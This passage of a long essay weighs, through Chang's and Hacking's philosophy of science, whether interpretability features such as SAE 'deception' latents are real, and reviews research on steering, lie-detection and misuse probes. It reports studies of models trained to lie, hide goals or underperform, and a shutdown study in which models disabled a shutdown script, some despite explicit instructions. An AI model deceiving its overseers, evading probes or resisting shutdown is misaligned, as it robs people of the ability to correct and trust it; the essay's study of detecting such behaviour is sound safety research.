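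Chang gives a partial answer by treating truth as a matter of degree. According to Ibarra Santacruz, Chang considers the objection that a plainly false theory, such as the flat earth, can work well enough within a small domain. He replies that such beliefs support fewer coherent activities than their rivals do, so they become less true as science progresses. For instance, a builder can treat the ground as flat when laying out a house, but a pilot can't when planning a flight from London to Tokyo. Ibarra Santacruz finds the reply incomplete because Chang doesn't specify which activities count for more. That seems right, because counting activities isn't enough when anyone can lengthen the list by adding trivial variations on the same task.

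### Who judges the success

Dewulf (2026), in *Chang’s Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, argues that coherence, as Chang describes it, is an evaluation that individuals make of their own activities, and that Chang is vague about what constrains these evaluations. If nothing does, two people could reach opposite verdicts about the same activity and neither would be mistaken.

Chang offers three safeguards: people must not deceive themselves, the coherence must be full, and a person's success must be causally connected to a reality independent of anyone's mind. Dewulf argues that all three conflict with one of Chang's main aims, which is to stop treating success in science as different in kind from success in daily life. Dewulf suggests that the community and the history of a practice could supply the constraints instead, but acknowledges that this fits badly with Chang's use of truth, reality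 and progress to defend the authority of science.

Chang doesn't appear to have answered Dewulf in print, but his book contains part of an answer. In it, he insists that whether our conceptions work in practice is not up to our whims and wishes. He also distinguishes, in Ibarra Santacruz's account, between framing and control: our minds supply the concepts we use to describe things, but they don't control how those things behave. These points rule out calling a sinking boat a success, but they do little to settle disputes about which aims matter or how much success is enough.

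Researchers who test features can limit this freedom more easily than most people can in daily life. Before they run a test, they can write down the aim and how they will measure it, for example by counting the false statements in 100 answers. Another team can then repeat the measurement. The researchers can still choose an aim that is too easy, and careful measurement will not correct that.

### Does steering rely on what the feature is supposed to mean?

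Hacking and Chang developed these ideas for physics and chemistry. The test below extends them to neural networks, and neither philosopher proposed it.

Taken literally, Hacking's slogan is too easy for a feature to satisfy. A researcher can add any direction to a network's activations, even one made of random numbers, so every direction would count as real. That is true in a sense, but the dispute is about what a direction represents. Chang's criterion is more helpful here because it depends on whether an activity relies on the properties by which people identify the entity. The property by which people identify a deception feature is that it supposedly represents deception.

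Suppose a customer-service model makes a false statement in 20 of 100 test answers. A team finds a latent labelled "deception" in an SAE's dictionary and subtracts its direction while the model runs, and the number of answers with a false statement falls to 8. The team has achieved its aim, but it isn't obvious that the label contributed to this, because the subtraction would have the same result if the latent were labelled "cooking".

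The label did matter earlier, when the team chose this latent out of thousands. The team should apply the method of difference to that choice by keeping the layer, the test questions, the scoring and the size of the change the same, but choosing a new direction without using the label. If the new direction works equally well, the team's success did not rely on the original direction representing deception.

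There are two useful ways to make such a choice. The team can draw a direction at random, or it can take one with an unrelated label from the same dictionary. The invented numbers below give the false statements per 100 answers for three possible outcomes:

| Direction subtracted | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Deception" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Random | 8 | 19 | 19 |
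| "Cooking" | 8 | 9 | 19 |

In outcome A, any disturbance of that size has the same effect. Perhaps the disturbed model gives short, vague answers, which contain fewer statements and therefore fewer false ones. The deception label would be an impostor in Chang's sense, because the team could have ignored it and done just as well.

Outcome B is less obvious, and it is the reason to include unrelated labels as well as random directions. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction the network uses. In $m$ dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between them averages $1/m$, so with 4,096 dimensions the cosine is typically about $1/64$. A random change therefore moves the activations only about one sixty-fourth as far along the deception direction as a change of the same size made directly along it. A random direction can easily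 fail because it hardly affects anything the network uses, so almost any direction from a good dictionary might do better. In outcome B the cooking direction is nearly as effective as the deception direction, so the success depends on disturbing something the network uses, but not on deception.

The choice of the deception latent made a substantial difference only in outcome C. Even then, one random direction and one unrelated label are not enough, since either might be unusual. If the deception direction were no different from random directions, it would have only a 1% chance of outperforming 99 of them. That calculation assumes that the team chose the latent by its label. If the team first tried 1,000 latents and kept the one that reduced false statements most, it should expect an impressive result by chance, and would have to repeat the comparison on new questions.

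Outcome C also leaves open what the direction represents. It might represent confidence, in which case subtracting it would make the model hedge and so make fewer definite statements, both true and false. When the model's records show that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, it should still say so plainly after the subtraction if the direction represents deception, but become vague if the direction represents confidence. Checking true statements in this way is the counterpart of staining DNA without a membrane, and the comparison with cooking can't replace it.

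A second direction that works equally well is not always evidence against the first. Another SAE, trained from a different random seed, might contain nearly the same direction, and using it would amount to the same intervention. Two quite different directions might also both represent deception. Chang's pluralism allows both to be real, and the team would misapply the method of difference if it took each as proof that the other was unnecessary. The team should therefore choose its unrelated labels before it knows their effects, and for reasons other than those effects.

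If the team only wants fewer false statements on questions like those it tested, it can rely on the measured effect and ignore the label, just as physicists solve Maxwell's equations without assuming an ether. It begins to rely on the label when it goes beyond its measurements, for example by assuming that the same subtraction will reduce lies about refunds, which it never tested. The deception feature becomes more real by Chang's standard if such predictions succeed where predictions based on the rival labels would have failed. Unless the team makes such predictions, its success in steering is no evidence that the direction represents deception.

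## Choosing the task that a feature must help with

Chang's account allows researchers to set an aim that is too easy or has little to do with why people worry about the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a procedure for choosing better aims. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judged its work by whether it helped with measurable tasks. The procedure is meant for choosing research projects and is not a theory of truth, but anyone deciding whether to accept a feature must also choose a task, because a feature can only be useful for something in particular.

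### From a real goal to a proxy task

The team starts by naming a "North Star", a goal that would help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One such goal would be to find out whether a powerful future model is pursuing a concealed aim. Nobody can test a method on a model that doesn't exist yet, so the team then picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. For concealed aims, the proxy might be an audit game. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and several teams who didn't know the goal tried to discover it with different techniques.

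To judge a proxy task, the team imagines succeeding at it and asks whether that would convince them they had made progress toward the goal. Many natural choices fail this test. Suppose researchers tell a model to lie in half of its conversations and find a latent that identifies those conversations perfectly. If their goal is to catch models that lie without being told to, this result is little evidence of progress, because the latent may be detecting the instruction rather than the lying itself. A better proxy would give the model a reason to lie without telling it to.

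In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the post appeared, Nanda described two ways research can go wrong. Researchers may fool themselves about what they have found, which an objective task helps prevent. They may also find something true but useless, so the task has to connect to a goal.

A proxy task can be a prediction about the model instead of a benchmark. One of Google DeepMind's examples is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. For a project that aims at understanding, the task can be as small as writing down what an intervention will do and then trying it. Researchers may also follow their curiosity first, preferably for a fixed period of about two weeks, and then look for a task on which their discovery makes a difference. If they can't find one after a real effort, the DeepMind team takes that as a bad sign.

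Once the team has a task, it tries the simplest methods first, a rule it calls method minimalism. These methods include prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Under this rule, researchers should design something more complicated only when these methods fail.

The team's study of shutdown shows how much this rule can save. A model was solving maths problems in a command-line environment, and a message warned it that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown before it had finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did so even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was confused about whether to finish the maths or allow the shutdown.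 When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. A latent labelled "self-preservation" would have had to improve on one sentence of prompting. (The explanation may not cover every model. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the extra sentence.)

The last step is to keep checking that the proxy still tracks the goal, because people trying hard to raise a score often find ways that don't serve its purpose. The team imagines a lie detector that responds only when a model writes an explicit admission such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The audit game, which the team admires, has a similar flaw. The auditors had access to a dataset containing the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search.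 An auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find.

Joshi and colleagues think that the procedure assumes what it was meant to avoid. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the goal only if it rules out other explanations of what is happening inside the network, ones that would also solve the proxy but fail at the goal. To check this, researchers must again ask what the network represents. The objection is sound, but someone who wants to accept a feature for a purpose needs to rule out only the rival descriptions under which it would fail at that purpose. The imaginary lie detector fails because nobody ruled out that it responds to confessions, which a few lies without confessions would have been enough to test.

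### Why reconstruction and sparsity were poor guides

The DeepMind team came to this policy after a disappointing year. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and at first it measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed a network's activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of that year, because nobody knew what a better score would allow people to do.

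A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody expected one, and an imperfect score doesn't show what is missing. Suppose one SAE accounts for 95% of the variation in a layer's activations and another for 90%, while the direction that matters for detecting deception accounts for only 0.1%. That direction could fall entirely within the 5% that the first SAE loses and within the 90% that the second keeps, which would make the first SAE worse for detecting deception despite its better score.

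The scores also don't determine what the latents mean. Joshi and colleagues point out that if an encoder's output is scrambled in any reversible way and the decoder first undoes the scrambling, the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. But a latent that responded only to speech might respond to a blend of speech and music after the scrambling. The sparsity penalty excludes many of these scrambled versions, but different sparse dictionaries can still get similar scores, as absorption illustrates.

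Earlier in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same DeepMind team had explained how they chose a better test. We have no list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's latents with, and the researchers doubted that one exists. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later, SAEs should already make something possible that was difficult without them. So they looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage.

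The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways that didn't occur in the training data. A detector built from a few latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns than one that uses all the activations. But ordinary probes did better, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. Reconstruction scores had been improving, so they could hardly have led the team to that decision. Because the task should have favoured SAEs, their failure on it was also more informative than a failure on an arbitrary task would have been.

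The team did not conclude that SAEs were useless. Nanda thinks they are good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but poor at detecting or changing a concept that researchers can already name. Anyone deciding whether to accept a latent should therefore specify whether the task is to find something unexpected or to track something known. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes the related complaint that most studies had judged SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error, and few had compared them rigorously with standard methods.

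The worry is older than SAEs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three ways to evaluate an explanation. Researchers can test it with real users doing a real job, such as doctors making diagnoses, give ordinary people a simpler exercise, such as predicting a model's output from the explanation, or compute a score without involving people, such as how sparse the explanation is. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought a score was most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that better scores go with better explanations. By that standard, an SAE's sparsity is weak evidence of its usefulness until somebody shows that sparser dictionaries help people with a task.

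Their term "proxy tasks" can mislead a modern reader. They used it for tests that rely on computed scores, while the DeepMind team uses it for the tasks it wants to replace those tests with. The audit game is closer to their first kind of evaluation, which allowed experts to work on a simplified version of the real job.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which substitutes suit which real uses. They proposed building a large table, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, and looking for patterns in it. This would take a lot of work, because each cell requires an experiment in a real application. They also argued that explanations are needed when the problem is incompletely specified, for example when nobody can list all the situations in which a system might do harm. A system that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need one, because people have tested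 it thoroughly in use. Choosing a task is difficult because features are most valuable where nobody can check the answers, but testing a feature requires known answers. Researchers can get round this by planting a hidden goal in a model, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

### Usefulness as a gain in expected utility

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a position paper, also proposes judging explanations by what they enable people to do, and says that the field lacks criteria for this, not methods. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman replies to such proposals that the criteria already exist. She objects that even a "concrete task" can be far too vague. "Detect whether a model's training data was toxic" might mean a dozen things, depending on what the auditor sees,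 how common toxic training is and how the researchers score the answers.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the task as a decision. The account below applies the paper's definitions to an auditor who must approve or reject AI models.

- The state $s$ is the fact that the auditor doesn't know, here whether a model is bad or sound.
- The action $a$ is what she can do, here flag the model or approve it.
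- The utility $u(a,s)$ is the score for taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. If only accuracy matters, it is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake.
- The signal $v$ is what she sees before she decides, such as whether a feature is active.

The auditor also needs to know how common each state is, and how often each signal occurs in each state. Without any signal, the best she can do is choose the action with the highest average utility:

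$$R_0 = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

With the signal, she can choose the best action for each value that it takes:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid v]\big]$$

The value of the signal is $R_V - R_0$. It can't be negative for an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore a signal that doesn't help.

Suppose that 20% of models are bad and only accuracy matters. An auditor who never flags anything is right 80% of the time, so $R_0 = 0.80$. A feature is active on 90% of the bad models, which are hits, and on 10% of the sound ones, which are false alarms. If she flags a model whenever the feature is active, she is right with probability

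$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.90$$

The feature is worth 0.10. Suppose she could instead ask each model a fixed list of questions and grade its answers, with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The questionnaire is right 89% of the time, so replacing it with the feature gains only 0.01. A paper could correctly report a gain of 0.10 and still give her almost no reason to use the feature if it took more resources than the questionnaire.

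She might also use both. The value of adding the feature $Z$ to a baseline $B$ is $R_{B,Z} - R_B$, and this depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the feature is wrong only about models that the questionnaire also gets wrong, having both is no better than having the feature alone, and the gain is still 0.01. If their errors are independent within each group of models, 1,000 models would divide as follows:

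| Which signals flag the model | Bad models | Sound models | More accurate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 153 | 8 | Flag |
| Feature only | 27 | 72 | Approve |
| Questionnaire only | 17 | 72 | Approve |
| Neither | 3 | 648 | Approve |

An auditor who flags a model only when both signals agree is right about 945 models, so adding the feature raises accuracy by 0.055 from the questionnaire's 0.89. That gain is more than five times what comparing the two separately would suggest. A feature that only equals a baseline may therefore still be worth having. Smith and colleagues allowed for this when they said that coming close to a baseline would be a good sign for SAEs if the method was different enough.

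The utility matters just as much. If missing a bad model is ten times worse than flagging a sound one, the auditor should flag a model whenever either signal does, even though the feature and the questionnaire are the same. The proportion of bad models also matters. If only 1% are bad, an auditor who never flags a model is right 99% of the time. Even when the feature is active, the chance that the model is bad is only about 8%, so an auditor scored on accuracy should ignore the feature, and its value is zero. It would be valuable if, for example, missing a bad model were fifty times worse than a false alarm. A claim that a feature is useful is therefore incomplete unless it states the utility and the proportion of bad models.

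All of this concerns an ideal decision-maker, but people often fail to use the information they are shown. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish how much a signal could help from how much it does help. In one demonstration, they trained two small language models on online comments, one with toxic comments and one without, and asked an auditor to judge which kind it was examining. An ideal auditor could extract almost all the available information from the three most important SAE latents. But the actual auditor's accuracy didn't improve with one latent, and it rose by only 0.02 with three and 0.04 with five. The auditor failed to use information in the latents, which suggests that it needed better training or a better display rather than a better SAE. The result is tentative because the auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person.

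They also reanalysed an experiment in which people had to recognize fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 0.10, while highlighting random words raised it by 0.07, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. A test of whether people decide better with a feature needs the same kind of control, such as a display of randomly chosen latents.

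Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it contains no new information. Explanations help in practice because people can't extract all the information from the input and prediction themselves. Hullman concludes that the task, not the method, determines the most anyone can gain, so researchers should check that a task leaves room for improvement before testing anything on it. The theorem must be applied carefully when the task is to identify which model one is looking at, because two models may give the same answer to the same prompt but have different activations. A feature can then carry information that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Tasks of this kind give features the best chance of adding something that careful reading could not.

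### The case for understanding first

The same month, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each printout gives a little information, which may mislead, while a debugger shows the programmer several mistaken assumptions at once. He also argues that future models will probably be very different from today's. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, but people who know why it works can tell which changes would break it.

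Gao argues that ambitious research can get feedback. To test a feature, for example, researchers can write an explanation of when it is active, replace its actual activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the network performs as well as before. This test is harder than reconstruction because the explanation has to be right as well as the dictionary. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to begin with looser ones. He can point to progress, though. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens and have 64 channels each. His group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models it trained specially to be easy to interpret.

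One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, because a person can't hold all the detail a network has learned, and a complete answer to even one question would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The commenter asked why the more modest goal of giving fairly robust answers shouldn't be called pragmatic. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods are of limited use because optimizing a model against a signal from its internals rewards it for evading that signal, whereas a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. This is a serious concern for anyone who accepts a deception feature and plans to use it in training.

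A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The team had already conceded in the post that the objection might be right and that some researchers should do curiosity-driven work. It argued only that such work is overrepresented, because many researchers enjoy it most, and that a two-week limit is a point at which to decide whether to continue. The disagreement is therefore about how much of this research to do, and the team has little evidence on that question. It admitted that it found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

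In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh makes a different complaint, that the policy combines the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a network's insides, but the policy compares their results with those of easier methods that ignore the insides. Researchers keep whatever does better in that comparison, whether or not anybody learned anything, and eventually people recognize only "the metric moved" as progress. Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026), which train the company's model Claude to translate activations into ordinary text. The text may describe reasoning that isn't in the activations, and nobody can trace a sentence back to the activations that produced it.

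The earlier post from DeepMind gives a partial answer. The team asks for comparisons with baselines when researchers offer a new method, and for nontrivial predictions that turn out to be right when they offer an understanding of something. Under that rule, a discovery about a network can count as progress even if it doesn't beat prompting at anything. But the team also wants the discovery to matter for safety, and it is easier to show that a score went up than that an insight matters, so the pressure Yogesh describes is probably real. His remedy, to commit either to understanding or to the metric, seems too strong, because a correct prediction about what a feature will do on new kinds of input is evidence of understanding and is often useful as well.

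*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* replies to both camps and tries to combine them. It proposes training an AI assistant to predict a network's behaviour from its activations, forcing the information through a short list of concepts that people can read. The list is sparse so that people can inspect it, not because the network is assumed to be built from those concepts. Researchers would still need to test whether this helps people understand the network better.

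Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to teams that need safety measures soon, and the ambitious one to anyone who wants a guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. The same division applies to a single feature. A proxy task can show whether a deception latent helps reviewers choose transcripts, but it can't prove that a model is honest whenever the latent is inactive. Ambitious research can't prove that yet either, since most of its results come from small models in controlled settings.

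## Testing whether a feature detects and predicts

A team can run two tests on a latent labelled "deception" without changing anything in the network. The detection test checks whether the latent's activity separates deceptive text from honest text. The prediction test checks whether someone who has read only the latent's description can say where it will be active. The two results can differ. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a latent that picked out the Italian entries in a dataset almost perfectly, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

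### How the detection test works

Researchers run the network on texts that already have labels, record how active each latent is, and train a probe on those numbers. With a single latent, the probe amounts to a cut-off. To choose several, Kantamneni and colleagues computed a difference for each latent $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} z_{ij}\right|$$

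Here $z_{ij}$ is the activity of latent $i$ on text $j$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with and without the property. They kept the $k$ latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the latents' activities into a probability. The natural baseline is a dense probe, the same kind of classifier trained on all the raw activations.

The usual score for a detector is the AUC (or AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gets 1, and a detector that tends to rank negatives above positives gets less than 0.5.

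A high AUC on texts like the training texts is weak evidence that the probe detects the property, since it may have learned something else that happens to accompany the property in that dataset. Researchers therefore repeat the test under distribution shift, for example on texts in another language.

### SAE latents against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues ran this comparison on 113 datasets, mostly with Google's Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included recognizing front-page headlines, basketball players, and sentences that follow logically from others. Like the DeepMind team, they hoped a few meaningful latents would be less likely to fit accidental patterns, and they expected this to help most when the training data were poor.

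They used five baseline methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. A common mistake is to try many SAEs and report the best test score, which will show some advantage by luck. To avoid this, they simulated a practitioner who picks a method by its score on separate validation data and only then looks at the test data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test score.

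With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as 2 examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This made validation scores unreliable, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no advantage on average.

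The tests of distribution shift used eight datasets with altered test texts, some of them translated and others with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Dense probes generalized better than SAE probes. One latent shows how an SAE probe could fail under such a shift. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Someone who had tested it only in English would have concluded that it detected the concept of a living room, when it had learned something closer to the English phrase.

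The researchers also tried to repair SAE probes by having an AI model rank the latents by relevance and dropping those that looked accidental. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it.

An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. On 60 datasets, using the highest activation raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the dense probes used only the last token, and when Kantamneni and colleagues gave them access to every token too, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

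One latent seemed to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people, but it was mainly active on punctuation. This exposed a flaw in the dataset, where the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. Logistic regression exposed the same flaw once the researchers looked at which tokens it responded to most.

Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that current SAEs gave no consistent advantage in probing, but they called their study a single data point, not a critique of the whole approach. They also conceded that even a dictionary of the network's true features might help a probe only a little. An SAE's failure to improve probing is therefore poor evidence about whether its latents match the network's own units.

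### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested a task closer to practical use. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma-2-9B to recognize harmful requests, some of which came with jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply. The out-of-distribution set used different requests and jailbreaks. It also included requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

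The dense probe was almost perfect out of distribution, with an AUC of 0.999. Most single-latent probes could not fit the training set. Probes with around 20 latents fit it and handled new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers suggested several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to express it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Its latents may also have represented the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones, so sparsity did not push the probe toward the real ones.

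One of their measurements helps to separate these. They trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the probe was not restricted to a few latents. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by about 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 out of distribution. The SAE must therefore have discarded some of the information that generalizes.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the dense probe also benefited when the team fixed a data problem they had found by inspecting SAE latents. One of the best latents was active on question marks, since only the harmless training examples contained questions, and the team removed such differences from the data.

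AxBench, a benchmark from about the same time that covers steering as well, also found SAEs to be weaker detectors than simple baselines. In an experiment with artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four modern SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Nanda gave the best defence of SAEs, which is that they are better at suggesting hypotheses than at tracking known concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) supports this with successes on open questions, such as which concepts predict whether readers click on a headline. A dense probe can't be used for that task because it can't produce a list of candidate concepts.

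### Detecting nothing and adding nothing

A detector can fail because it detects nothing, or because a method that takes fewer resources works at least as well. The "living room" latent detected almost nothing in French, so it isn't worth using on French text, even if the alternatives take far more resources. The 20-latent probe for harmful intent did detect something, and it was the worse choice only because a dense probe did better and took few resources. The 20-latent probe could become worth using if the dense probe were unavailable.

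Dense probes need labels, for example. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many. They trained probes on 20 models and defined a probe's error as 1 − AUC. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe with $D$ labels, they found that the error approximately follows

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

$E(N)$ is the lowest error a probe can reach with any number of labels. For one type of probe that judges whether statements are true, on the Qwen2.5 models, $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.49 with 30 labels (barely better than guessing), 0.32 with 1,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. A latent that someone chose by reading its description needs no labels, so it might have a lower error than the probe when there are few labels.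 The latents in the 113-dataset study lacked this advantage because the researchers used labels to select them.

Comparisons can also fail because the task leaves no room for improvement. Wu and Wei found that on several public safety datasets a probe is nearly perfect with just 32 labels, often because the words alone reveal the label. Their own datasets pair texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

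*Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, with the confidence that the model assigns to its own output. In every model above 410 million parameters, confidence detected hallucinations about as well as the probes or better, so the probes clearly added little. A probe is still useful if someone must block an answer before the model writes its first word, because there is no output yet whose confidence could be measured.

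### Probes for lies

A dense probe also finds a direction in the activations. If researchers say that this direction stands for deception, it is a candidate feature, just as an SAE latent is. Such directions perform much better than SAE latents, but their performance depends heavily on the kind of lie.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models, which they instructed or pressured to give false answers to trivia questions. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. They also rechecked a well-known earlier deception probe, which had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected an error in how its threshold was set, the probe caught 73.2%.

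They then trained 13 models to lie without being told to. One set of models believed that the user was a woman, used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers checked that such beliefs appeared in the chain of thought. On these models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities got much worse, even though the researchers had retrained it for each model. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. The median for the earlier deception probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies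 visible there.

The earlier probe's AUC on these models was 0.75, well above chance, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. However, the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat data, was apparently wrong for these models. The probe could still be of some use to a reviewer who reads the highest-scoring transcripts, but it would not work as an automatic alarm.

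What do these probes track, if not lying? von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones. But a probe could do that just by noticing that the model was playing a character. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the same flat-earther instructions. They also built a test in which only the false answer obeyed an instruction. For instance, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". Some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

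| How researchers trained the probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | False answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| On answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| On orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| On 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| On facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last column suggests that the first three probes partly track disobedience. In their training data, lying and disobeying had usually gone together. von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the bottom row to break that link, so its perfect score there is no surprise. Its performance on the characters is better evidence, since it had never seen them in training. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the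 characters. (These scores assume that a lie is whatever contradicts the default assistant's beliefs. Someone who thinks that a model playing a flat-earther sincerely holds the character's beliefs would label the data differently.)

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a probe does poorly in new situations because the information is missing or because the probe reads the wrong part of the activations. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.71 on a model that conceals insider trading in a report and 0.61 on a model that deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on those situations did far better, so the information was there.

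They then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play data vary most. An AI model described each component from the examples at its extremes and rated how well it should carry over to other kinds of deception. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.88 on insider trading but only 0.66 on underperformance. This result partly supports the original hope behind SAE probes, that readable directions would help people discard accidental patterns, but it comes from one small model and the directions were not SAE latents.

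Even with better probes, researchers would still lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). Verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the examples that researchers can verify may be the easier ones.

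### Misuse probes in use

Misuse is easier to label than deception, because an expert can read a request and judge whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work behind probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini models. Their main difficulty was distribution shift, especially from short prompts to very long ones:

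| Detector | Long attacks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99% | 48% | 6.2% |
| Selected new probe | 3% | 42% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6% | 21% | 2.0% |

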